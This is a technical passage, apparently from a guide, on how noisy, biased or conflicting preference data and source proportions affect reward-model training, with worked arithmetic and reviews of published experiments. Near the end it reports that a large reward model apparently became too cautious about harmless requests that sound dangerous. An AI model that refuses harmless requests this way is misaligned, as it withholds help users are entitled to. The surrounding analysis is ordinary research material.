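Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels, so it restores the score gaps that flips shrink. Its denominator reaches zero when 50% of labels are flipped, where the labels contain no information. According to the guide, flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise, although some estimates for HH-RLHF are higher.

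Applying this correction to one noisy source within a pool could backfire. Dividing by 1 − 2e makes each noisy label count for more, but under the majority-vote model it should count for less. At 40% flips, a noisy pair with a gap near zero would push the scores five times as hard as a clean one. If the pool had ten times as many noisy pairs as clean ones, it would then be worth 0.48 times as much as the clean data alone, compared with 0.82 under equal weighting. The correction makes sense for a single dataset with the same flip rate throughout, but a builder who mixes sources also needs to consider how to weight them.

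Pan and colleagues instead leave out the labels that fit worst with those of similar responses, up to a set share of the data. They added random errors to HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the method worked best when the share it left out was close to the share of errors added. A builder with a real dataset would have to estimate the share of errors first.

### Errors that lean one way

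The formula gives a different result when the flip rate depends on the pair. Suppose the shorter answer is better in a fifth of a source's pairs, and careful readers prefer it 90% of the time. The source's labellers like long answers and reverse 60% of the labels on these pairs, but make no mistakes elsewhere. The better answer then gets 0.6 + (1 − 1.2) × 0.9 = 0.42 of the labels on these pairs, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse one.

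The source's overall flip rate is only 12%, which would be harmless if the mistakes were random. They aren't, and adding more data from this source makes the problem worse. On the affected pairs, s is −0.2, so five biased pairs cancel the signal from one clean pair, and with more than five per clean pair the majority is wrong. Giving the source a smaller weight limits the damage, but no positive weight makes these pairs useful.

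Two known problems may have caused systematic labeling errors. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, so a dataset with GPT-4 labels may teach a reward model to prefer that style. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. A software error usually affects the same kind of case every time, so the wrong labels may not have cancelled out.

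Researchers disagree about which comparisons labellers tend to get wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers who are more likely to be wrong when two responses have similar scores, and describes this as more realistic than random flips. It sets the chance of a correct label to σ(β · Δr), where Δr is the difference in scores and β is the labeller's reliability. This is the Bradley-Terry model with every score multiplied by β. Such mistakes shrink all the gaps between scores by the same factor and preserve their order, so they are among the least harmful.

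More worryingly, Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. For the smaller model, the close-pair flips changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, the clear-pair flips on 23%, and flipping half of all labels at random on 44%. This is surprising because, under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reversed label on a clear pair pushes hardest against what the model has learned. It is also hard to reconcile with the Fudan team's result that flipping the lowest-strength pairs helps, unless the two rankings picked out quite different pairs. Someone should repeat the experiment before builders rely on it.

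Systematic errors don't always do harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares random labels with consistently shifted ones. With shifted labels, average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, close to the 0.843 from clean data. With entirely random labels, it fell to 0.532. The decline sped up when 75% of the labels were random. If a random label is right half the time, that is equivalent to flipping about 37% of labels, close to the point where Shen and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

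A consistent error probably does the most harm when it depends on something the reward model can detect in the text, such as length or style. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates this case separately from random flips and from flips on clear-cut pairs, and tests every method on 5,000 comparisons with clean labels. Clean test labels are needed to find such an error, because a reward model that has learned the labellers' bias will score well on test pairs from the same labellers.

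## What happens when sources prefer different things?

A preference source can hurt a reward model even if every label in it is correct. When the labellers of two sources judged responses by different standards, the pooled data contains opposite labels for similar comparisons, and the reward model may learn the standard the builder did not want. The damage depends on how much of the pool each source supplies and on whether the text shows which standard applies. In an experiment with five public datasets, pooling lowered the accuracy of a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model by about 3 points on average. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters lost no accuracy on average, though they were still slightly less accurate on helpfulness and harmlessness.

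### Prompts, responses and standards of judgement

A source can differ from the target in its prompts, its responses or its labellers' standard of judgement.

A difference in prompts is often harmless. OpenAI's summarization data contains only requests for summaries, so it teaches a reward model little about code or dangerous requests but doesn't contradict data on them. Bai and colleagues mixed summary comparisons with their helpfulness and harmlessness data and found no loss of accuracy on summaries or the other comparisons.

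The responses can differ even when the prompts are similar. HH-RLHF's replies come mostly from 52-billion-parameter models of 2022 and are about 80 tokens long. SHP's are Reddit comments, and those in Skywork's 80,000-pair set average 527 tokens. Training on HH-RLHF alone gives a reward model few examples of the long, polished answers that a current policy writes. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem in their own project. They collected comparisons first of replies from their initial models, then of replies selected by an early reward model, and finally of replies from policies retrained about once a week. The last round added many more high-quality replies, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies.

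Sources contradict each other when they judge replies by different standards. If a user asks how to pick a lock, a labeller judging helpfulness may correctly choose the reply with instructions, and a labeller judging harmlessness may correctly choose the refusal. Reddit users may upvote a funny comment over a dull but correct one, while a dataset of mathematical solutions marks the correct solution as chosen. The Chatbot Arena votes that lowered safety scores in the Tulu 2.5 experiments may be another example.

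The three differences often come together. In Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, workers chose the better reply at each step, so the conversations tended to improve as they went on. Red-teaming workers chose the more harmful reply, so their conversations got worse. The two halves of HH-RLHF therefore differ in their replies as well as in the standards used to judge them. Bai and colleagues thought this decline was useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably poor for teaching good behaviour, and suspected that it caused subtle problems when they trained policies.

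### How a larger source reverses a preference

Suppose a builder wants a reward model to follow the standard of a small source, which supplies 10% of the pairs. Its labellers prefer response A to response B with probability 0.8. A larger source with a different standard supplies the other 90%, and its labellers prefer A with probability 0.4. In the pool, the share of labels favouring A is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

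Most of the labels now favour B, so the reward model scores B above A. The result depends on the small source's share of the pairs.

| Small source's share of the pairs | Labels favouring A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The small source needs more than 25% of the pairs to restore its preference order. In general, if the small source's labellers prefer A with probability p and the larger source's labellers prefer A with probability q < 0.5, the small source's share must exceed (0.5 − q) / (p − q).

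With 10,000 pairs from the small source and 90,000 from the large one, the builder could bring the share favouring A above one half by cutting the large source to fewer than 30,000 pairs, collecting more than 20,000 new pairs by the small source's standard, or counting each existing small-source pair more than three times in the loss. Adding pairs from the large source lowers the share. With 900,000 of them it falls to about 0.404, and adding more never brings it back above one half. Random label flips at a rate below 50% cannot reverse the majority preference.

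Judged by the small source's preferences, ranking B first instead of A lowers a reward model's accuracy on the affected comparisons from 80% to 20%. If such comparisons make up a tenth of the builder's test, overall accuracy falls by 6 points. On a test from the large source, however, the same pool causes no negative transfer, because the pooled model is right on 60% of these comparisons, which is as good as a fixed ranking can do there.

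### When the model can tell the sources apart

The calculation assumes that the reward model gives A and B the same scores whichever source the comparison comes from. But a reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn different rules for different sources if the text reveals the source.

Even an imperfect clue to a pair's source can let the reward model learn both orders. Suppose a certain kind of prompt appears in 90% of the small source's pairs and 10% of the large source's. Out of 100,000 pairs, 9,000 from each source then have it. Among those 18,000 pairs, the share favouring A is 0.6, so the reward model can rank A first. Among the remaining 82,000, the share is about 0.405, so it can rank B first. The model's ranking then matches the small source's order on 90% of that source's pairs, even though the source supplies only 10% of the data. With the numbers above, this works only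 if the clue is more than three times as common in the small source as in the large one.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the best-known case. Some of Bai and colleagues' reward models scored below chance on the standard that was scarce in their training data. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so these models had learned to favor responses that were worse by that standard. Training on a mixture fixed this, and larger models were more accurate on both standards and much less sensitive to the mixture's proportions.

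The arithmetic suggests why. The proportions decide which order a network learns if it cannot separate the two kinds of prompt, but they matter much less if it can. Larger networks are probably better at separating them. Harmful requests seem easy to recognise, since Bai and colleagues could reject most of them with a detector for unusual inputs, even when it had few or no harmful examples to learn from.

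The policies benefited too. Those trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful replies, while those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were very helpful and much less harmful. Touvron and colleagues dealt with the same tension in Llama 2 by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

In other conflicts, the reward model has less information about which standard to apply. A question on Reddit and a question to a chatbot can have the same wording, so the reward model may have to tell SHP from UltraFeedback by the style of the responses. During PPO, the policy soon writes responses that match neither source. The training data then doesn't determine which standard the reward model will apply, and high accuracy on held-out pairs from both sources would not reveal the problem.

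### A bound on the error

Ben-David and colleagues (2010) worked out how far this kind of mismatch can raise a model's error in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Their result covers classifiers with two possible answers, and picking the better of two responses is a task of that kind. Suppose a builder gives each source a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and trains on the weighted mixture. In words, the guarantee is

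error on the target ≤ lowest error any available model has on the target + sampling term + sum over the sources of weight × mismatch

The sampling term reflects the limited number of pairs. It shrinks as the total grows and is smallest when each source's weight equals its share of the data. Each source's mismatch has two parts. The first measures how far its inputs differ from the target's in ways that matter to the models under consideration. The second is twice the combined error of the single model that does best on the source and target together.

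Differences in prompts and responses raise the first part, and conflicting standards raise the second. In the reversal example, the best single ranking puts A first. It is wrong on 20% of the small source's pairs and 60% of the large source's, for a combined error of 0.8. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this error. The builder can lower its effect only by giving the large source less weight, which raises the sampling term. Down-weighting therefore helps most when the small source already has many pairs.

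The guarantee is too loose to predict how much a particular source will hurt. In the example, the large source has a weight of 0.9 and alone adds 0.9 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.44 to the bound, even though no error rate can exceed 1. The sampling term is also usually very large for networks with billions of parameters. The theorem still shows which part of the problem more data can solve.

### Five datasets, apart and together

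Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, measured these effects on reward models of four sizes. Their five sources were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, counted separately, and comparisons from Open Assistant, WebGPT and OpenAI's summaries. The sources ranged from 17,106 pairs (WebGPT) to 92,858 (summaries), and the team sampled or repeated pairs until each supplied 40,000. Losses in the pooled model therefore cannot come from a large source outweighing a small one.

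In the first experiments, Pythia 1.4B, a small open language model, was trained on each source separately and tested on all five. Training on one source lowered accuracy on others. On the harmlessness test pairs, training on harmlessness shifted scores in one direction from the untrained model's, and training on any of the other four sources shifted them in the opposite direction. The sizes of the scores also varied a good deal between models.

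The main experiment compares each single-source model with one model trained on the whole pool, using test pairs from the single-source model's own source. For any one source, this is close to an additive comparison that adds the other four sources at once, although the pooled model also trains for more steps. Each cell below gives the single-source model's accuracy, then the pooled model's. The averages are recalculated from the five columns because several of the printed averages do not match them.

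| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | Open Assistant | WebGPT | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.8 → 65.0 | 69.1 → 64.6 | 62.4 → 60.1 | 65.7 → 66.0 | 62.6 → 57.5 | 65.5 → 62.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.1 → 66.5 | 70.8 → 66.7 | 60.9 → 63.4 | 64.9 → 64.5 | 62.3 → 59.0 | 65.4 → 64.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1 → 72.1 | 74.8 → 72.7 | 63.6 → 64.6 | 67.1 → 72.0 | 68.7 → 69.3 | 69.4 → 70.1 |
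| Llama 2 13B | 75.3 → 73.9 | 74.8 → 73.9 | 66.0 → 65.4 | 67.1 → 72.0 | 71.2 → 69.6 | 70.9 → 70.9 |

Pooling hurt the smallest model on four of the five targets. The average drop in accuracy halved at 2.8 billion parameters and disappeared at 7 billion. Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models have enough capacity to handle the differences between sources. However, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell at every size, and these are the two sources that conflict most clearly. The good averages of the Llama models come largely from WebGPT, which gained almost 5 points. WebGPT is the smallest of the five sources, so its model stood to benefit most from extra pairs. Its test set has only 901 pairs, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

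The two smaller models in the table are Pythia and the two larger ones are Llama 2, so some of the improvement could come from a better base model rather than from size.

Zeng and colleagues also tried keeping the five models separate and averaging their scores for each response. Accuracy was between 53% and 58%, far below both the pooled model and the single-source models. They took this as a sign that the sources' preferences conflict. But averaging gives more influence to sources whose models produce more widely spread scores, regardless of the sources' merits, which could also explain the low accuracy. Putting all five models' scores on the same scale first would have separated the two explanations.

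### Over-rewarding and the MORE training scheme

Accuracy on the larger models barely changed, but the size of the scores did. Zeng and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sorted test pairs into ten groups by the probability the reward model gave its preferred response, then compared the average probability in each group with how often the model was right:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in group) × |accuracy in group − average probability in group|

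An ECE of 0.05 means that the predicted probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average. Pooling raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.054 with Pythia 1.4B and from 0.033 to 0.057 with Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 13B did no better, going from 0.028 to 0.056. Greater capacity therefore helped preserve the ranking of responses more than the size of the reward gaps between them.

They trace the problem to over-rewarding, their term for giving some responses extreme scores. They describe each score as the sum of a shared reward, which reflects what all the sources have in common, and a drift, which comes from the habits of particular sources. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the total gap between two responses' scores. If a helpfulness pair has a shared gap of 0.5 and a drift gap of 0.5, the loss widens both equally. On a harmlessness pair with the same shared gap, those habits might produce a drift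 gap of −0.8, which would put the wrong response 0.3 ahead.

Pooling was not the main source of the extreme scores, however. On Llama 2 7B, the unusually large positive gaps on helpfulness pairs averaged 1.15 for the model trained on helpfulness alone and 1.05 for the pooled model. On Pythia 1.4B, pooling reduced the corresponding average for harmlessness pairs from 0.85 to 0.53, as the reversal arithmetic would predict when sources disagree. Only the 7B model's harmlessness scores became more extreme with pooling, rising from 1.07 to 1.21.

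To limit drift, Zeng and colleagues propose a training scheme called MORE (multi-objective reward learning). Each batch contains 16 pairs from every source. The algorithm computes how each source's pairs would change the reward model's final layer. It then chooses nonnegative source weights that sum to one and make the combined change as small as possible, and weights each source's loss accordingly before updating the whole network.

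Suppose one source would change a parameter in the final layer by +2 and another would change it by −1. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make these changes cancel. Equal weights would change the parameter by +0.5, in the direction of the source with the larger change. When both sources would move the parameter in the same direction, the scheme gives more weight to the one with the smaller change.

| Base model | Accuracy, pool / MORE | ECE, separate models / pool / MORE |
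|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 62.6 / 63.3 | 0.036 / 0.054 / 0.036 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.0 / 64.0 | 0.034 / 0.046 / 0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1 / 70.3 | 0.033 / 0.057 / 0.046 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.9 / 70.3 | 0.028 / 0.056 / 0.050 |

MORE recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that Pythia 1.4B had lost and made almost no difference to accuracy on the larger models. It recovered all of the lost calibration at 1.4B but only about a fifth at 13B. Smaller updates tend to leave smaller gaps between scores, so part of the calibration gain may follow from the method's design. Dividing every score by a constant after training also shrinks the gaps without changing accuracy, but Zeng and colleagues did not include this correction among their baselines.

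The policies offer some evidence that MORE doesn't only shrink scores. Zeng and colleagues had Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model, write four responses to each helpfulness and harmlessness prompt, then trained it on the response the reward model scored highest. With Llama 2 7B reward models, GPT-4 preferred the MORE policy in 45% of comparisons and the ordinary pooling policy in 32%. They attribute the result to MORE's lower calibration error, but shrinking all the scores would not change which of the four responses scored highest. The two reward models must have ranked some responses differently, even though their accuracy on the two sources was nearly identical (72.3% and 72.4%).

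In another test, they trained reward models with MORE on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, then added Open Assistant, WebGPT and the summaries one at a time. Calibration error on helpfulness and harmlessness fell as they added sources. So adding sources with different standards can help when the training method limits what the reward model learns from their disagreements.

### Do larger models always cope?

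Results from Bai and colleagues' models, which have up to 52 billion parameters, fit the trend in Zeng and colleagues' table, but later results on RewardBench fit it less well. In the Tulu 2.5 experiments, the six-source mix improved the 13B reward model but lowered the 70B model's scores by more than 8 points in both Reasoning and Chat Hard. When Liu and colleagues replaced the RLHFlow pool with their own 378,000 pairs, the 27B model gained almost as much as the 8B one, so the two were about equally sensitive to the choice of sources.

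Different tests may explain the difference. Bai and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues tested their models on held-out pairs from the training sources, which still contain clues to their source. A large model can learn each source's standard and apply it to that source's test pairs. RewardBench's main categories consist mostly of pairs from elsewhere, so the reward model has to apply one of its learned standards without a reliable clue about which one to use. If so, a bigger model is unlikely to resolve a conflict on prompts that look unlike any of its training sources.

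### Skywork's adversarial safety pairs

Liu and colleagues also ran an additive comparison on WildGuardMix, a source with its own standard. They turned it into preference pairs by choosing the refusal for harmful prompts and the compliant answer for harmless ones. Some of the prompts are adversarial, meaning their writers disguised a harmful request or made a harmless one look suspicious.

An early reward model trained on the other datasets already judged most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so the team left them out. The team then added the adversarial pairs and trained again. On its internal validation set, general accuracy fell by more than safety accuracy rose. Adding the adversarial pairs was therefore negative transfer if the target was general preference, but it helped if the target was safety.

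To solve this, the team kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model had already classified correctly. Safety scores then improved, with a negligible effect on other scores. The loss partly explains why a reward model can improve by training on pairs it already gets right. Misjudged pairs produce the largest gradients, so dropping them removes the strongest pressure to change existing preferences. Training on the remaining pairs still widens the score gap between preferred and rejected responses, and that can carry over to harder prompts.

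It isn't clear why the dropped pairs did harm. They may have taught the reward model to favour refusals whenever a prompt looked elaborate, which would conflict with the general data. Some may also have been mislabelled, since a reward model tends to disagree with wrong labels too. The filter removes both kinds, along with any correct pairs that could have taught the model something new about safety. Liu and colleagues published no figures for this comparison. They also did not report results for a random subset of the same size, which might have worked as well.

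Later in the same project, the RewardBench team warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the Magpie part of their data overlapped with prompts in the benchmark. After Liu and colleagues removed them, the overall score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 with the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 with the 27B model, and Safety and Reasoning improved on both. This was unexpected, because training on test prompts usually inflates scores. They suspect that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences other than the ones RewardBench tests. ArmoRM had chosen the winners in those pairs, possibly by a different standard. This is only weak evidence, because the gains are about half a point from single runs and the team had also started using a small validation set to decide when to stop training.

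### Shortcuts that belong to one source

Sources can all favour correct and useful answers and still teach a reward model different habits. Ye and colleagues describe the problem as shortcut learning. Labellers care about some features of a response, such as correctness, while others are incidental, such as length, an agreeable tone or flattery. If the incidental features are more common among the chosen responses in the training data, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding them. It will then do well on test pairs where the same pattern holds and much worse on pairs where it doesn't.

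In the RLHFlow pool, SHP's labels favour longer responses and OpenOrca's favour shorter ones. A reward model trained on SHP alone could do fairly well on held-out SHP pairs just by favouring length, then fail on OpenOrca. SHP has about 13 times as many pairs as OpenOrca, so in a pool of both the reversal arithmetic applies, with the shorter answer as response A.

A reward model could also learn both preferences, because Reddit comments are easy to tell from a language model's answers. Formatting can cause the same problem. If the strongest response model in one source uses more headings and bullet points than the other models, that source's labels will favor the layout along with the content.

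Ye and colleagues' remedy, called PRISM, changes the loss in two ways. It measures how similar two responses are in each shortcut feature, using a number that is 1 when they match and close to 0 when they are far apart, and subtracts a multiple of that similarity from the gap:

loss = −log σ(gap − λ₁ × similarity) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between score and each shortcut)

For a pair with a gap of 1.0 and λ₁ set to 0.5, the first term rises from 0.31 to 0.47 if the two responses have the same length, but stays near 0.31 if their lengths are very different. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where length can't explain the preference. The second term penalises any correlation between score and shortcut within a batch of responses. The penalty for a correlation of 0.19, which Dong and colleagues measured between reward and length for UltraRM, is about ten times the penalty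 for 0.06.

Builders can measure a shortcut with a simple count, such as the number of tokens, or have a language model rate features such as flattery. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM consistently improved accuracy on test data unlike the training data and made the resulting policies less dependent on shortcuts.

The correlation penalty may miss shortcuts in a mixed pool because the method does not check each source separately. For example, if a reward model favours long Reddit comments and short OpenOrca answers, these opposite preferences can cancel in a batch containing both, leaving a correlation between length and reward near zero and almost no penalty. Calculating the correlation separately for each source would reveal both preferences.

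## Does a large dataset reduce the influence of a small good one?

Dilution occurs when a small good source loses influence because a larger one supplies most of the training signal. It can happen even if every label in the larger source is correct and both groups of labellers judge by the same standard, so it is separate from label noise and conflicting preferences. Researchers do not seem to have tested it by itself. The experiments that vary a source's share of the pool use sources that conflict, and some found large effects. The best-supported way to protect a small source is to train on the large one first and the small one last.

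### Shares in the Skywork pools

Liu and colleagues worried that Magpie, which supplied about 93% of their 378,000-pair pool, could weaken the influence of the other datasets. HelpSteer2's 7,221 usable pairs made up 1.9% of the pool, and OffsetBias's 8,504 pairs made up 2.2%. In the filtered set of 81,973 pairs, HelpSteer2 made up 8.8%, OffsetBias 10.4%, and Magpie still 73%.

An average training step of 128 pairs contains two or three HelpSteer2 pairs with the larger pool and eleven with the filtered set. But the team made two passes through each dataset, so both models trained on every HelpSteer2 pair twice. The larger pool added about 4,600 steps, nearly all of them spent on Magpie.

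If the team had instead stopped both runs after 1,281 steps (two passes over the filtered set), the model trained on the larger pool would have seen fewer than half of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and those only once. So with a fixed number of steps, a small source gets less training as its share of the pool shrinks. With a fixed number of passes, it gets the same training however large the pool is, so dilution can do harm only if the extra updates from the large source undo some of what the model learned from the small one.

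The gain of about a point from filtering doesn't measure dilution, because the choice of pairs and the length of training changed along with each dataset's share of the data.

### Why a source's influence differs from its share

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient that pushes a pair's two scores apart has size 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. At the start of training, most gaps are close to zero and most pairs have a gradient of about 0.5, so a source's share of the total gradient is about equal to its share of the pairs. Later in training, a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of +2 has a gradient of 0.12. A pair whose label contradicts what the model has learned, with a gap of −2, has a gradient of 0.88, more than seven times as large.

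Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs from a small good source and 9,000 from a large one. In the large source, 1,800 pairs contradict all the others, either because the labels are wrong or because the labellers used a different standard.

| Group | Pairs | Share of the push at the start | Share once gaps reach +2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small source | 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Large source, agreeing pairs | 7,200 | 72% | 33% |
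| Large source, contradicting pairs | 1,800 | 18% | 62% |

Late in training, the contradicting pairs have more than three times the influence that their number suggests, and the small source has half.

The outcome is different if all 9,000 pairs are correct and compatible. Suppose the model quickly learns the large source, reaching a gap of +2 on its pairs, while the small source's harder pairs still have gaps near zero. The small source then supplies 32% of the push with 10% of the pairs, and 76% once the large source's gaps reach +4. Easy, correct pairs automatically influence training less as the model learns them, so compatible data should do little lasting damage if training continues long enough.

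These shares are only a rough guide to influence, because a pair's effect on the network also depends on its content. The effects of pairs with a common bias add up, while those of random mistakes partly cancel, so 62% overstates the effect of random errors. A network can also memorise a contradicting pair. The pair's gap then turns positive and its push on the network shrinks, but the change it has already made to the network remains.

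Builders can alter these effects by changing the loss. Focal loss multiplies each pair's loss by a power of 1 − σ(gap), which makes hard pairs count for even more. With it, Liu and colleagues' 27B model scored 93.6 on RewardBench, against 93.8 with the ordinary loss. It gained 0.4 points on Chat Hard and lost 1.5 on Chat. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) takes the opposite approach and looks for a loss under which a flipped pair has no influence on the trained model, however extreme the pair is. It notes that more than 20% of the labels in a preference dataset may be wrong. Such a loss would protect a small source from a large noisy one, but the small source's own pairs might also have little influence if the model had already learned the opposite preference from the large one.

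### Experiments that change a source's share

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) contains the most direct test of how a group's share affects a reward model. It used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different tastes, then trained a single reward model, built on Tulu 2 7B, on their combined preferences. It varied the ratio of users between the groups.

| Majority to minority | Minority's share | Accuracy on majority's preferences | Accuracy on minority's preferences |
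|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss came at the first step, when its share fell from a half to a third. This fits the reversal arithmetic for conflicting sources. Policies trained with these reward models followed the same pattern. Judging by the minority's standard, GPT-4 preferred the 1:1 policy's answers to the starting model's 52.0% of the time, but preferred the 10:1 policy's only 45.1% of the time. By the majority's standard, the rate barely changed, from 56.0% to 55.1%. The policy test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

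The accompanying theory gives a lower bound on how far the learned reward lies from the one that suits a particular group:

mismatch ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the model's internal features. Cutting a group's share from a half to one eleventh raises 1 − η from 0.50 to 0.91, which nearly doubles the bound. But the bound goes to zero as ε does, so the theorem gives no reason to expect harm from a small share when the sources agree. It doesn't rule harm out either, because it is only a lower bound.

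Bai and colleagues varied the split between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, keeping the training set at 42,000 pairs. Each step replaced 4,200 pairs of one kind with 4,200 of the other. A fall in accuracy on the reduced kind could come from its smaller share of the data or from having fewer pairs of that kind to learn from.

Their second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a dataset's share, because it changes only the weight on the harmlessness loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. If each loss is an average over its own pairs, this change cuts helpfulness from half of the total weight to one eleventh. The larger model's 1.5% drop is small for such a large cut. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, so accuracy on a compatible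 source would probably fall less. Mixing summaries and dialogue, which do not conflict, had not lowered accuracy, but the team tried only one mixture.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of dilution. Isolating it would require combining two compatible sources, using the same pairs from the small one in every run and increasing the number from the large one.

A model may still learn a pattern more slowly when it appears in only a small share of the data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. In most pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about level on the first group and rose roughly with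 the logarithm of the number of training pairs on the second. The model eventually learned the minority pattern, but each doubling of the data added only about the same gain in accuracy.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in theory in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They show that a model trained on all the data can end up very close to one that has learned only the majority's traits, and derive a minimum amount of extra training needed to go beyond that. They tested this on images and tabular data, so applying it to reward models is an inference. It suggests that a builder who stops training when overall accuracy levels off may stop before the model has learned much from the small source.

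### Do larger models protect a small source?

A larger network has more capacity to learn separate rules for separate sources, which should protect a small source. It can also memorise more of a large source's mistakes.

The loss-weighting experiment of Bai and colleagues supports the first idea, since the larger model lost much less accuracy. In Zeng and colleagues' five-source experiment, the average loss from pooling disappeared at 7 billion parameters. *WorldPM* reports a related advantage for larger models. As the forum data grew, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of six test sets with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The larger models also relied less on length and formatting.

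The main evidence for the second idea is the Tulu 2.5 mix, which hurt the 70B reward model in two categories and helped the 13B one. Cohere's developers also saw memorisation, and *Command A* (2025) reports that their reward models' performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. On a test of harmlessness, more forum data lowered the error of the smallest *WorldPM* model, made little difference to the 7B one and raised the error of the 72B one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had become too cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous. If so, the largest model had learned more of the forum's standard than the target called for.

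Size therefore does not reliably protect a small source. The number of training passes may matter as much as size, because networks memorise individual labels most easily when training repeats them. *WorldPM* trained its models on each forum pair once, and their accuracy on held-out forum pairs kept rising with more data and larger models.

### Capping the large source or repeating the small one

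The simplest way to raise a small source's share is to use less of the large one. Meta's developers did this for *Llama 2* (2023). They trained the helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's own helpfulness data plus an equal amount sampled from its safety data and the public datasets. They trained the safety model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. They chose these proportions after extensive experiments, and saw no negative transfer from the public datasets.

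The 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful for comparisons in which both responses were safe. Safety labels give little guidance on such pairs, so they did little to counteract the helpfulness data there. A small share of the training data may be enough for a source that covers cases the large source doesn't.

More recent projects also set shares by hand. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its judgments. Its training data has 12,000 pairs with critiques derived from human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference label. The 82,000-pair pool in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) includes HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which together have about 50,000 pairs and could make up around 60% of it. HelpSteer2 alone was under 2% of the larger Skywork pool.

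Capping can mean discarding most of the data. To give HelpSteer2 a 20% share of the 378,000-pair Skywork pool, the team would have had to discard about 92% of the other pairs. Repeating each HelpSteer2 pair 13 times would reach the same share without discarding any, but the model would then train on each of those pairs 26 times in two passes through the pool. NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry models had overfitted HelpSteer2 after a single pass.

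### Training on the large source first

Builders can train on the large dataset first and then continue on the small one alone, which uses all the data without repeating any. Every update in the second stage comes from the small dataset, whatever its size.

Developers have done this for years, calling it preference model pre-training. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes training on a large set of comparisons and then on human judgments of the Qwen models' own responses. The first stage produced a model that generalised well to unfamiliar data, and the second improved it significantly on the company's own comparisons. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes training a separate reward model on each public dataset, then using the datasets whose models scored well on in-house tests for the first stage. The second stage used the developers' own human annotations.

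*Command A* describes a reward model trained on about 4 million "lower quality" samples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. The developers moved samples to the first stage when a model's label disagreed with the human annotation. Batches had 1,024 samples in the first stage and 16 in the second, so the good data supplied 8% of the samples but about 85% of the training steps. The second-stage steps were also smaller, since the maximum learning rate was 13 times lower. The reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench.

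The method also works with very small expert sets. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a reward model for music on machine-labelled pairs for 2,000 steps, with softened labels to prevent overconfidence, then finished on 6,647 samples with human judgments. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences tends to learn those of the majority, so *PAFO* (2026) continues training it on each minority group's data to get a separate model for that group.

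These projects show that developers find the order useful, but they don't compare it with leaving the large source out.

### Fifteen million forum votes, then a small dataset

Wang and colleagues made that comparison with the *WorldPM* models. They fine-tuned reward models on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and the RLHFlow pool (about 800,000). For each dataset, they started one model from the plain language model and another from the version already trained on the 15 million forum pairs, so the two differed only in the forum training.

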